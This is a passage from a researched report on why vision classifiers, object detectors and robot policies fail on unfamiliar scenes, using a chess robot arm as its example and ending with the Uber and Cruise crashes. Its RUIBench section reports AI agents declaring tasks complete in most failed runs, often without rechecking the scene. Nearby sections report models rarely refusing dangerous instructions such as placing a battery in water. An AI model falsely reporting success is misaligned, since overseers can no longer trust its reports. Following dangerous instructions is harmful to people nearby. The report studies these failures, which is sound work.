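Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not directly apply to images, because a camera has a maximum brightness and a photograph multiplied by 100 is no longer a photograph. They also multiplied random noise by increasing amounts until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median multiplier was 1.5 for a network that had learned handwritten digits, 8.1 for one that had learned CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten categories) and 28.1 for one that had learned house numbers. Most of the results were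 no longer valid images. But when they forced the pixels back into the permitted range, every ordinary network they tested was still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the images. So the effect also occurs with valid pixel values, though noise that has been brightened and cut off to fit that range is still very unlike anything on a chessboard.

The theorem doesn't apply to some networks. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, note that layer normalisation, a step that rescales a layer's features to a standard size, keeps the logits within bounds however extreme the input is. Transformers, the type of network behind many current vision models, normally include this step. But bounded logits don't guarantee low confidence, since logits of only 9 and 3 were enough for 99.6%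 in the earlier example.

An image of a finger on e4 is not far from the training data in the theorem's sense. The finger lies under the same lamp as the pieces, its pixels fall in the same range, and most of the crop around it may be ordinary chessboard. People have to measure how confident a network is about images like that.

### Confidence on real images that do not belong

Hein and colleagues also tested their networks on real images from other collections. Each network in the table had ten classes, so its confidence could have been as low as 10%.

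| The network had learned | It was then shown | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | New handwritten digits | 99.1% |
| Handwritten digits | Handwritten letters | 82.1% |
| Handwritten digits | Pictures of clothing | 65.4% |
| Handwritten digits | Photographs in shades of grey | 49.2% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | New CIFAR-10 photographs | 94.9% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | House numbers | 80.0% |
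| CIFAR-10 photographs | Photographs from CIFAR-100 | 76.4% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Classrooms | 73.8% |

Confidence falls on every unfamiliar collection of images but stays far above 10%. The digit network's confidence falls least on letters, which look the most like its training images. Letters and digits both consist of pen strokes, and a letter l and a digit 1 may be the same stroke.

A robot arm acts on single images, however, so its developer needs to know how many unfamiliar images would pass a threshold. If the digit network's threshold is set to accept 95% of real digits, it also accepts 37% of the letters but only 0.3% of the grey photographs. For the CIFAR-10 network, a threshold set the same way accepts 78% of the house numbers. A fingertip among pawns is probably closer to the letters than to the grey photographs, though nobody seems to have measured this.

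Ovadia and colleagues measured calibration on distorted photographs, which can't be done with house numbers because every answer is wrong. They made 80 distorted versions each of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by applying 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths. For an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, half of the versions had a calibration error above 12.7%, and a quarter had an error above 28.8%. Temperature scaling lowered those figures to 4.9% and 18.0%, and averaging the outputs of ten separately trained networks lowered them to 3.7% and 11.0%.

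The upper figures matter most for a robot. A developer who tests the example arm with a slightly dirty lens may get reassuring results without learning how the arm behaves when the lens is badly smeared.

### The case that strange inputs make networks cautious

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) dispute that overconfidence is the normal response to strange inputs. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, they argue that as inputs get stranger, a network's outputs often drift towards one constant answer, roughly the best it could give without using the input. For a classifier, that answer gives each label a probability equal to its share of the training data. If half of the example arm's training crops showed pawns, the classifier's output would drift towards "pawn, 50%", and the 90% threshold would stop the arm.

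The researchers tested this on eight datasets of images and text. They measured how strange each collection of new inputs was by training a separate, simple model to tell it from the training inputs. The more surely the model could do this, the stranger they counted the collection. The original network's outputs were closer to the constant answer on stranger collections. This held for several types of network and three loss functions.

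Their explanation is that each layer of a trained network responds strongly to the few combinations of features that are common in the training data, and only weakly to others. An unfamiliar input tends to produce those other combinations, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer. The final output then comes mostly from constants that each layer adds regardless of the input. In their experiments, those constants added up to an output very close to the mix of training labels.

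This is compatible with the theorem, in which the logits grow to infinity, because the two results concern different changes to the input. Hein and colleagues multiply one input by ever larger numbers, so its features grow. Kang and colleagues rotate, blur or replace images that stay within the normal range, and the features usually shrink. The table above fits the second account better, since confidence falls on unfamiliar collections. It falls only a little on collections that resemble the training data, and on the dogs that Li and colleagues showed to a network that had learned to recognise cats. If a finger produces the same features as a pawn, there is no reason to expect those features to shrink.

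Kang and colleagues also report exceptions. Digits that they deliberately altered to mislead a network produced larger features than normal digits, and outputs further from the constant answer. A network that estimated people's ages moved towards the constant answer when the photographs were blurred, but away from it when they were speckled with noise. It gave higher ages for the speckled faces, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles, much as a chess robot might mistake a round fingertip for the head of a pawn.

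The constant answer can also be a confident one. If 95% of the developer's training crops showed pawns, the classifier's output for unfamiliar images would drift towards "pawn, 95%". That answer would pass the threshold because the classifier had stopped responding to the image. Without a threshold, the arm would grip even at "pawn, 50%", since pawn would still have the largest value.

Kang and colleagues demonstrated this last problem with a game in which a right label earned one point, a wrong one lost four, and declining to answer scored zero. An ordinary classifier never declined, however strange the images got. They also trained a network to predict the score of each option, including declining. With ten classes, a label chosen at random is right one time in ten, so it scores $0.1 \times 1 - 0.9 \times 4 = -3.5$ on average, which is worse than declining. As the images got stranger, this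 network's predictions drifted towards −3.5 for every label and 0 for declining, so it declined more often. The drift therefore makes a machine safer only if its developers have set it up to lead to a cautious answer, such as declining.

Most of these tests used strange versions of familiar things, such as sketches of objects that the network had learned from photographs. The tests provide less evidence about objects that belong to none of the network's classes.

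### Measurements on newer models

The networks that Guo and colleagues tested in 2017 are now old, and their finding that more accurate networks are more overconfident hasn't held up in general. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) examined newer families of models and found that vision transformers were much better calibrated than their predecessors.

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that three even newer models, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, are underconfident on familiar ImageNet photographs, meaning they are right more often than their confidence implies. ConvNeXt labelled 86.2% of the images correctly but had a calibration error of 9.4%, while an older vision transformer labelled 81.8% correctly and had an error of 3.8%.

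Hekler and colleagues then tested the models on 97 shifted versions of ImageNet, most of them artificial distortions. The older models became more overconfident as the distortions got stronger, while the three newer ones became better calibrated. On ImageNet-V2, a new set of real photographs, calibration errors were 2.2 to 3.7 percentage points lower than on the original test images for the newer models and 1.6 to 5.1 points higher for the older ones.

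This is real progress, but it depends partly on the newer models starting out underconfident. Shifted images raised confidence relative to accuracy in all the models. The newer models' confidence shifted less, and their underconfidence gave them some margin before they became overconfident. A developer who sees the underconfidence in tests and corrects it removes that margin. At the two highest strengths of distortion, every correction method that Hekler and colleagues applied to EVA left it worse calibrated than no correction. The pattern also did not fully hold for medical images, where the type of network mattered more than how new it was. As in the study by Roschewitz and colleagues, every image still belonged to one of the classes, so these tests can't show whether an underconfident chess classifier would give a finger a lower score than an overconfident one would.

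Another kind of model learns from pictures paired with text. CLIP, the best-known example, can classify an image without any training on the specific classes, by comparing the image with the name of each class and choosing the closest. It has been trained on a huge variety of images, which might help it notice a finger among chess pieces. *COOkeD* (2025) compares such models with ordinary classifiers. CLIP was generally better at flagging images quite unlike the known classes. But where the whole type of image was unfamiliar to it, as with close-up textures, it was very poor at flagging images that resembled the known classes, and a small ResNet trained on textures did far better. Used in this way, CLIP still usually ends in a softmax over the class names, so if a developer supplies only the names of the six chess pieces, it will classify a finger as one of them.

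Larger vision-language models answer questions about a picture in words, so they are not limited to six classes and can answer "a finger". Getting a trustworthy confidence from them is harder. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model with seven billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), answered 2,000 questions about photographs. Its average confidence was 99.9%, but only 55.6% of its answers were right. Every answer had a confidence of at least 90%, so the example arm's threshold would have accepted all of them, including nearly 900 wrong ones.

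Some of this overconfidence may come from how the researchers computed confidence. They used the probabilities of the words in very short answers, which can be close to 100% for reasons unrelated to whether the answer is correct. SmolVLM2-500M, a model with half a billion parameters, was also overconfident in the same test, with a calibration error of 22.8%. But its confidence at least varied from answer to answer and gave some indication of which ones to trust. The two models differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show that smaller models are better calibrated.

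A developer can instead ask such a model to state its confidence in words. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) gives calibration errors of 43.2% for a model with four billion parameters and 40.2% for one with eight billion. Training with a method called *VL-Calibration* (2026) reduced these to 11.6% and 8.1%.

The same study also measured how much a model's stated confidence depends on its description of the image, its reasoning and its conclusion. The dependence was weak before the special training and slightly weaker afterwards, and it was weakest for the description. Yet a hand review of 1,000 answers in *VL-Calibration* found that most of the confident mistakes began in the description, which either included something that was not in the picture or got a visible detail wrong. If a robot relied on such a model, its confidence could be about right on average over thousands of pictures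 but hardly change when the model misdescribed the finger in front of it.

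## How object detectors and learned robot policies fail on unfamiliar scenes

A classifier only labels image crops that other software has selected, so its error with a finger would be to mislabel it, not to overlook it. An object detector also has to find the objects in the picture, and it can miss them. A learned policy turns the picture into a movement, and it may produce no label that anyone could check.

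### How a detector gets from a picture to a few boxes

Suppose the developer of the example arm replaces the 64 crops with a detector that processes the whole picture. Detectors start with far more boxes than there are objects, usually about 1,000 per picture (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025, *FindMeIfYouCan*). Most of these boxes contain bare board, a bit of table or half a rook, so the detector needs a way to reject them.

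*The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection* (Dhamija, Günther and colleagues, 2020) describes several detector designs. Faster R-CNN adds a background class to the softmax, so a version for the six types of chess piece would output seven values that sum to one. RetinaNet gives each class a separate yes-or-no score, so all six chess scores can be low at once. Detectors in the YOLO family also give each box an "objectness" score, which is meant to be high only if the box contains a known object.

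The background class is a version of the "anything else" class and has the same weakness, which is that its training examples can only come from pictures the developer already has. Dhamija and colleagues point out that the background score tends to be higher than the correct class's score even on familiar objects, so the detector compares each of the other six scores with a threshold instead of picking the largest of the seven. If the threshold is 0.4, the detector labels a box that scores 0.55 for background and 0.42 for pawn as a pawn.

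Developers usually set that threshold where the detector does best on familiar test pictures. It removes most of the boxes, but several may still surround the same pawn. Many detectors then apply non-maximum suppression, which keeps the box with the highest score and deletes others that overlap it too much. The measure of overlap is

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area inside both boxes}}{\text{area inside at least one of them}}.$$

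This step can remove a finger from the output. Say a pawn has a box 40 pixels wide and 80 high, and a fingertip touching it has a box of the same size, shifted 10 pixels to the side. The boxes share 2,400 pixels and together cover 4,000, so the IoU is 0.6. If the detector labels both as pawns and the limit is 0.5, it keeps only the box with the higher score. A pawn score of 0.93 and a finger score of 0.90 would remove the finger's box. If the finger scored 0.97 instead, the detector would remove the pawn's box and the gripper would go to the finger.

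### A wrong label or no box

Dhamija and colleagues were the first to set up a formal test of detectors on objects outside the classes they had learned, a problem known as open-set detection. In their opening example, they ran detectors trained on 20 everyday classes on pictures containing elephants, clocks, scissors and wrenches, which were not among those classes. Faster R-CNN returned "cow" with a score of 0.96 and "horse" with 0.93, presumably for the elephants, and RetinaNet returned "cow" with 0.77. They also found that YOLO's objectness score is high for many unknown objects, although YOLO's designers had described it as the probability that an object is a known one.

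The opposite error is to treat the unknown object as background, and training can encourage this. If hands appear at the edges of the training photographs and nobody draws boxes around them, the detector learns to treat hands as background, even if the developer added those photographs to make it more robust.

Researchers missed much of this error for years because of how they tested detectors. The usual tests ran the detector on pictures that supposedly contained none of the known classes, collected the boxes it drew, and checked whether an unfamiliarity score (a number meant to be high for unfamiliar inputs) could flag them. A common measure is FPR95, the share of unfamiliar inputs wrongly accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones. The calculation leaves out any object that the detector didn't box. For example, if 100 pictures each contain one unknown object, and the detector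 boxes 41 of those objects and the score flags 40 of the boxes, FPR95 is an excellent 2.4%, but the robot has no information about the other 59 objects.

Montoya and colleagues found that a Faster R-CNN trained on driving scenes drew no box in 59% of the pictures in one standard test collection and 45% in another. For a version trained on 20 everyday classes, the figures were 27% and 36%. Some of the pictures also contained objects from the training classes, such as people and dining tables, so some of the boxes that earlier studies counted as wrong were right.

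They removed those pictures and sorted the rest by how much the unknown objects resembled the known ones. Zebras and foxes count as near for a detector that knows horses and dogs, and everyday objects count as farther for one that knows only road scenes. On average, the methods they tested correctly flagged about 14% of the near unknown objects. Of the farther ones, methods that relied on the detector's output scores flagged about 3%, and methods that used its internal features flagged about 9%.

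The detectors found unknown objects more easily when they resembled known classes, but were also more likely to give those objects a known label. They mostly ignored objects that looked less like the known classes. Classifiers partly show the reverse pattern, since the strangest images are usually the easiest for them to flag. A detector can only flag what it has put a box around, and it draws boxes around things that look somewhat like its classes. By this reasoning, a single upright fingertip might be labeled a pawn while a whole forearm across the board got no box, though no one has tested a chess detector this way. Lowering the threshold for keeping boxes would probably find more unknown objects, but it would also cause more false alarms.

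Newer detectors do better. In *Beyond Known Objects*, Zhang, Lu and Betz (2026) compared five detectors designed to find unknown objects, including their own, NAN-SPOT. They tested the detectors on 890 photographs in which people had labelled 1,853 objects outside the 80 known classes.

| Detector | Unknown objects found | Times an unknown object got a known label |
|---|---|---|
| CAT | 9.6% | 4,131 |
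| OW-DETR | 13.5% | 3,755 |
| HYP-OW | 37.5% | 881 |
| PROB | 37.6% | 1,855 |
| NAN-SPOT | 39.2% | 308 |

(The counts can exceed 1,853, presumably because several boxes on one object each count.)

The best detector cut wrong labels by more than 90% compared with the worst, but about 60% of the unknown objects still went undetected. That figure somewhat overstates the problem for a robot, because it averages over increasingly strict requirements for how closely a box must fit, and even a poorly fitting box around a hand would be enough to stop an arm. However, incomplete labels had made earlier results look better. HYP-OW found 48.7% of the unknown objects in an older version of the collection, in which people had labelled only 433 such objects.

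To see why ordinary confidence does so badly here, Zhang, Lu and Betz also compared the distributions of scores for known objects, unknown objects and background, using a distance that is zero when two distributions are identical. Known objects were 0.530 from background but unknown ones only 0.126, so a threshold that removes the background also removes most unknown objects. NAN-SPOT adds a second number for each box, the total size of its feature values divided by how many of the features are active, and a small model combines this with the confidence and the box's size and position. This raises the distance between unknown objects and background to 0.538. The small model had learned from a few hundred photographs with labelled unknown objects, so it had some information about what unknown objects look like. Most of the benefit came from combining the confidence with the box's size and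 position, since leaving out the second number only lowered the share of unknown objects found from 39.2% to 37.4%.

### Small errors in a learned policy

A learned robot policy outputs movements instead of boxes, and it has no background class. Developers usually train it on demonstrations, which are recordings of a person or program moving the arm, paired with the camera images from each moment. The policy learns to reproduce the demonstrated movement for each image. It gets no examples of what to do in situations the demonstrators never reached, and good demonstrators rarely get into trouble.

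The policy produces a movement for any image, just as a classifier produces a label. If the gripper is 2 centimetres too far left and no demonstration passed through that position, the movement depends on which learned patterns the image triggers. It may bring the gripper back or take it further left.

Unlike a classifier's output, a robot policy's output changes its next input. A classifier that gets one image crop wrong can still get the next one right, but a wrong movement can put a robot arm in an unfamiliar position, where another mistake is more likely.

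A simple count shows how much this can matter. Suppose a policy makes a mistake on one step in 1,000 in familiar positions, and a movement takes 100 steps. If every mistake stayed isolated, there would be 0.1 wrong steps per movement on average. Now take the worst case, in which the first mistake puts the arm somewhere unfamiliar and every later step is wrong too. The chance that this has happened by step $t$ is at most $t/1000$, so the average number of wrong steps is at most

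$$\frac{1 + 2 + \dots + 100}{1000} = 5.05,$$

about fifty times as many. Doubling the length of the movement doubles the first figure but roughly quadruples the second.

Whether errors grow like this depends on whether the policy corrects them. Let $e_t$ be the gripper's distance from the demonstrated path, and suppose each step multiplies it by a factor $a$ and adds a fresh error of 1 millimetre, so that $e_{t+1} = a\,e_t + 1$. If $a$ is 0.8, the policy undoes a fifth of its error at every step, and a gripper that starts on the path is 4.5 millimetres off after ten steps and never more than 5. If $a$ is 1.2, it is 26 millimetres off after ten steps, about half a square on a tournament board. Some policies, such as Kripner and Straka's, take several steps between sets of camera images and can't correct errors during those steps.

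An obvious remedy is to put mistakes and recoveries into the demonstrations. Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) did this in *RUIBench*, where they trained a four-billion-parameter model to operate simulated arms. In about half of the scripted demonstrations, they added random errors to the arm's target, with a standard deviation of up to 8 millimetres, and had the script recover from wherever the arm ended up. They trained the model to imitate the recoveries but not the errors. Its success rate rose from 1.9% before training to 27.3% after. But this compares the trained model only with the untrained one, so the recoveries may account for only part of the gain.

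### What happens when the camera or the arm starts somewhere else

The best evidence on unfamiliar positions comes from moving the arm before it starts. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, took ten vision-language-action models, which are policies that take an instruction in words as well as camera images. They tested them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as picking up a can of soup. Most of the models succeeded in over 85% of the original tasks. The researchers then changed one thing at a time. They moved the main camera, started the arm in a different pose, changed the lighting or the textures of the room, or added objects and moved the target. Success rates for five of the models, in per cent, were:

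| Policy | Original | Camera | Start pose | Lighting | Background | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 31.6 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 70.4 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 70.3 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 34.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 77.1 |

OpenVLA-OFT's success rate falls by 60 percentage points when the arm starts in a pose that the demonstrations didn't start from, even though the task and the objects stay the same. We would expect such a drop if the policies mostly fail to steer back to the demonstrated path, but we can't tell from success rates alone at which step a movement went wrong.

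The original scores were also a poor guide to robustness. UniVLA originally succeeded 95.2% of the time and π0-fast 85.5%, but moving the camera cut UniVLA's success rate to 4.3% and π0-fast's to 66.4%.

Part of the difference between policies comes from where the cameras are. OpenVLA-OFT has a second camera on the robot's wrist, which moves with the arm. A version without it succeeded in only 16.8% of tasks when the main camera was moved. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the main camera, three policies with a wrist camera still succeeded in 43% to 67% of tasks. When they blacked out both cameras, the success rate fell to almost zero.

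Several policies did nearly as well with unfamiliar objects scattered around the scene, but much worse when the target was in a new place. Fei and colleagues conclude that the policies had partly memorised where things were. The small effect of unfamiliar objects is probably reassuring for a household task, but it may be worrying when the object is a hand on a chessboard. LIBERO-Plus counts a run as successful if the robot completes the task, so a policy that ignores everything except its target scores well, and it might ignore a hand too.

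In tests of OpenVLA-OFT, two changes together generally hurt performance more than their separate effects would predict, so a developer who tests a dim lamp and a shifted camera separately may overestimate how well the arm will cope with both at once.

More varied training helped unevenly. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT further on over 20,000 successful runs with varied scenes. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% when the camera was moved, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% when the start pose was changed. Even the first gain should be interpreted cautiously, because the same software generated the extra runs and the test scenes, so the moved camera was largely no longer unfamiliar.

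### Why agreement among predicted movements is not evidence of safety

A policy doesn't output a class label whose confidence could be questioned, but many policies can generate several candidate movements for the same image. A narrow spread among these candidates can look like confidence, for example when twenty of them all end within 2 millimetres of the same point.

The spread of a policy's candidate movements mostly reflects how much the demonstrations varied in situations that produce similar features. If half the demonstrators carried a knight round the left of a bishop and half went round the right, the candidates will be widely spread, and all of them may be fine. When every demonstrator picked up a piece on e4 by coming straight down, the candidates will be close together because the policy has learned only one way to move there. If the image of a finger on e4 produces much the same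 features as a piece, the candidates will still be close together, and all of them will end at the finger.

Some policies output only one movement, so they have no spread to measure. Those trained to minimise the squared distance from the demonstrations tend towards the average of the demonstrated movements, which in the first example goes straight through the bishop.

Fei and colleagues changed the instruction from picking up the alphabet soup to picking up the tomato sauce, with both in the scene. Success dropped almost to zero, and in the runs they examined, the policies tended to carry out the original movement. Giving OpenVLA-OFT no instruction at all hardly affected its success in one group of tasks. A policy that reaches for the soup whatever the instruction would probably generate candidate actions that agree closely even when all of them are wrong, so measuring their spread would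 not reveal the error.

Other policies depend too much on the wording of the instruction. Karnik, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models*, used a vision-language model to write new instructions for tasks that a policy could already do. Their example is a robot that opens a drawer when told to open the drawer, but fails when told to grip the handle gently and pull. With the new instructions, one policy's success rate fell from 90% to 53% on one set of tasks and from 79% to 3% on another. This finding may be compatible with the LIBERO result. In LIBERO, the task is often clear from the scene, so a policy can succeed without using the instruction. In Karnik and colleagues' first set, many tasks are possible at the same table, so the policy needs the instruction to identify the right one.

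### How far newer policies have come

Robot policies have become much better at handling changed start poses within a year. On the finished LIBERO-Plus benchmark, which has 10,030 variations, the best of the 2025 policies in Fei and colleagues' comparison succeeded 46.2% of the time when the robot started in a changed pose. *ΔWAM* (2026) describes a policy that reached 96.2%. It is a world action model, which predicts how the scene will change as well as how to move. The next best policy in that comparison was only 6.5 points behind, so the improvement isn't confined to one design. *ΔWAM*'s policy also wasn't pretrained on the huge collections of robot data that several of its rivals used, which suggests that larger models and more data are not the only way to fix this problem.

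Its success rate was 87.8% across all the variations, compared with 98.2% on the original tasks. Camera movements and large rearrangements of the objects are still its weak points. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that another recent policy, ABot-M0, fell from 96.75% on the original tasks to 80.03% on the variations without extra training. On tasks that involve picking out particular objects, ABot-M0 succeeded in all 500 original runs and in 83.4% of runs on the variations.

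These results are much better than those from 2025. But near people, failures matter more than successes, and they are still much more common in unfamiliar scenes. *ΔWAM*'s policy fails 1.8% of the time in familiar scenes and 12.2% in unfamiliar ones, nearly seven times as often, and ABot-M0's failure rate rises about sixfold. Not every failure is dangerous. A gripper that closes on air counts as a failure, and LIBERO-Plus includes no people, so these rates don't measure the risk of injury.

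### The fallen knight in RUIBench

General-purpose models can now operate robot arms without robot-specific training, by calling software tools that take pictures, locate objects and move the gripper. They can also describe a scene in words, which might help them notice when something has gone wrong. RUIBench, published in November 2026, tests these models on 30 tasks, including a chess problem in which the arm has to capture a black king with a white knight, following a newly stated rule about how the knight moves.

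In one simulated run, GPT-6 Astra, working through OpenAI's coding agent Codex, removed the king and tried to put the knight on the king's square. The knight fell over, and two pawns were disturbed. The model then ended the run by declaring the task done, although its closing message described the knight as "lying sideways after recovery". In a different run, it had to stand dominoes in a row leading to a bell. It again declared the task done, in a message that mentioned a fallen domino.

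Bai and colleagues then gave a fresh copy of GPT-6 Astra the last camera images from each run, along with the instruction and the hint, but not the run's history. It classified both runs as failures. The reason it gave for the chess problem was that the knight lay near the edge of the board instead of on the king's square.

So the images contained enough information, and the model could use it. Across the benchmark, Codex declared success in 70.9% of its failed runs, and Claude Code, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, did so in 82.1%. For 23 tasks where the final images reveal the outcome, the fresh copy recognised 80.9% of Codex's false declarations as false, and 70.2% of Claude Code's. It also accepted over 95% of the true declarations, so it wasn't simply rejecting everything. Codex had made 92.1% of its false declarations without looking at the scene again, and Claude Code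 had made 69.7% of its own that way.

The experiment doesn't show why the fresh copy did better. It might be because the fresh copy had a shorter text to process, only one question to answer, or no earlier plan in front of it. The fresh copy also missed about a fifth of Codex's false declarations, and Bai and colleagues had left out six tasks because it rejected many true successes on them.

Checking each action separately made little difference. The researchers added automatic checks on whether each grip or placement had worked, which agreed with human judgments 88.6% of the time. When the model received the results, the share of failed runs that it declared successful only fell from 87.5% to 81.2%. Automatic retries lowered the share to 75%, but they fixed just two of 32 failed grips and didn't raise the success rate. Checks on individual actions can miss a failed move, since a knight can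 be gripped and released correctly and still end up on the wrong square.

This would mean that the example arm might not stop even if its model outputs a sentence such as "there is a finger on e4", unless something in the system makes the arm respond to that output.

### What larger models have not fixed

General-purpose models are rapidly getting better at controlling robot arms. In *Inspect Robots*, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave several of them control of a real two-armed robot for four tasks, such as stacking bowls and capping a pen. GPT-6 Astra scored 33 percentage points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 24 points higher than Opus 5. On RUIBench's simulated tasks, the two large models succeeded about 70% of the time without special training, compared with 1.9% for the small one.

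Robot policies have become better at controlling robots, but they aren't as good at judging danger. Leet and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which a policy based on GPT-6 Astra took several unsafe actions, damaged the hardware and forced the tests to stop. They also gave six models dangerous instructions. Four usually refused to stab a baby doll, but none refused more than 5% of the time when told to put a can of compressed air on a burner, a screwdriver in a toaster or a lithium battery pack in water. Better recognition would not have helped, because a model has to find the right object to carry out these instructions.

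Success rates also fell when the agents moved from simulation to a real arm. On five of the RUIBench tasks, Claude Code's fell from 80.0% to 39.4% and Codex's from 75.4% to 56.9%. The real objects differed from the simulated ones, so some of the drop may be due to harder tasks. But Bai and colleagues also point to slipping grips and imprecise sensors. The robot's two cameras sometimes disagreed about an object's position by up to 1.5 centimetres, roughly the width of a fingertip.

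Compounding errors also reappeared. In simulation, Claude Code scored 90.0% on these tasks when it wrote short programs of several actions and 66.7% when it chose one action at a time. On the real arm, the short programs did worse, scoring 36.0% against 42.0% for single actions. One program placed three dominoes without checking the gaps between them and then reported success. In successful runs on the real arm, the models often placed an object, looked at the result and made small corrections.

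Large models are also slow. Bai and colleagues measured about 4,000 replies from three of them and found that a quarter took longer than about 8 seconds, so they built an 8-second delay into the simulation. The arm holds still while the model works, but everything else keeps moving, and a child can put a hand on the board and take it away within 8 seconds. In a real-robot game of Simon Says, where the target moved between replies, only a set of programs written by Codex avoided this delay. They reached the target in all five layouts because they kept checking the camera while they ran instead of waiting for the model.

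## Accidents in which machine perception was investigated

Laboratory tests like these measure how often a machine fails, but not how a failure leads to an injury. The best evidence on that comes from the few accidents where investigators obtained the machine's own recordings. Engineers have published nearly second-by-second accounts of two of the five cases below. Both involve self-driving cars, whose software, much like the example arm's, detects an object, labels it and plans a movement. For the other three, the public evidence consists of police statements, recall notices and an entry in an incident register.

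### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide street, away from any crosswalk. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The main source is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Uber gave the agency the car's data.

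The car had eleven cameras, eight radars and a lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Its software could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", meaning unknown. It detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, at about 44 mph, and then labelled her as follows:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
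| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian. Its wrong labels did the most harm because it discarded an object's earlier positions whenever the label changed. It needed those positions to predict where the object would go, combining them with a typical goal for the object's class. It normally gave bicycles and vehicles in a lane the goal of continuing along it. An object labelled "other" got no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Herzberg was walking towards the car's lane the whole time, and the lidar kept measuring her position, but after each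 label change the software had only one position to use, which wasn't enough to calculate her speed or direction.

The car could have stopped in time, even with Uber's limits on braking, if the software had made a correct prediction when the label first became "bicycle", 2.6 seconds before impact. The car was then about 50 metres from the point where it hit her. Uber limited the software's braking to 7 metres per second squared and let it increase by at most 5 metres per second squared each second, so full braking took 1.4 seconds to reach. A car going 20 metres per second covers about 26 metres in that time and another 16 before it stops, 42 in all.

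The software predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact, with about 22 metres left. It then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do, because the company worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently when it didn't need to. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the software didn't alert the operator when the delay began. By the time it ended, braking within Uber's limits could no longer prevent the collision. In that situation, the software was designed to sound a warning and slow the car gradually. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

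The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by a personal phone. The operator looked down 23 times in the almost three minutes before the crash. The last glance began six seconds before impact and lasted about five seconds. The NTSB also blamed other factors, including Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators.

Uber had also set Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the result is probably optimistic, but the system would likely have made some difference.

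Herzberg's death involved wrong labels, but it is a poor example of a confident error. The label changed several times in about a second at one point, and the NTSB's timeline gives no confidence scores. "Other" was a reasonable label for something the software could not identify. The problem was that the planner treated an unknown object as a fixed one that the car could steer around. Of the four kinds of failure, this combined a wrong label with a bad action, and I would give more weight to the action.

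After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and to brake as hard as its limits allowed even when braking could only soften a collision. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that the new version would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before impact. That is encouraging, but Uber's engineers already knew what this version had to recognise.

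### The Cruise taxi in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman in a San Francisco crosswalk and threw her in front of a driverless taxi in the next lane. The taxi, owned by the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, ran her over and stopped, then drove about 20 feet with her underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise (2024) gave a California regulator a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman (2024), who works on self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, combined the timelines from both in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* and drew harsher conclusions.

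The taxi's software had tracked the woman correctly as she crossed its lane and stopped in front of the Nissan. The paths it predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but the software didn't use this information. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the taxi did. As she tumbled over the Nissan, the software labeled her a pedestrian only intermittently, the last time 0.3 seconds before the taxi reached her. The taxi braked anyway, because its software had registered that something occupied the space ahead. Cruise's rule for unknown objects was more cautious than Uber's, because in a collision Cruise's software treated anything that wasn't a vehicle as a possible person.

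The software then misjudged the woman's location. After a collision, it worked out which side of the taxi had been hit from the objects it had tracked just before. The woman was so close to the front of the taxi that the lidar sensors could pick up only one raised leg, which was pointing towards the next lane. The software placed her beside the taxi and recorded a side impact.

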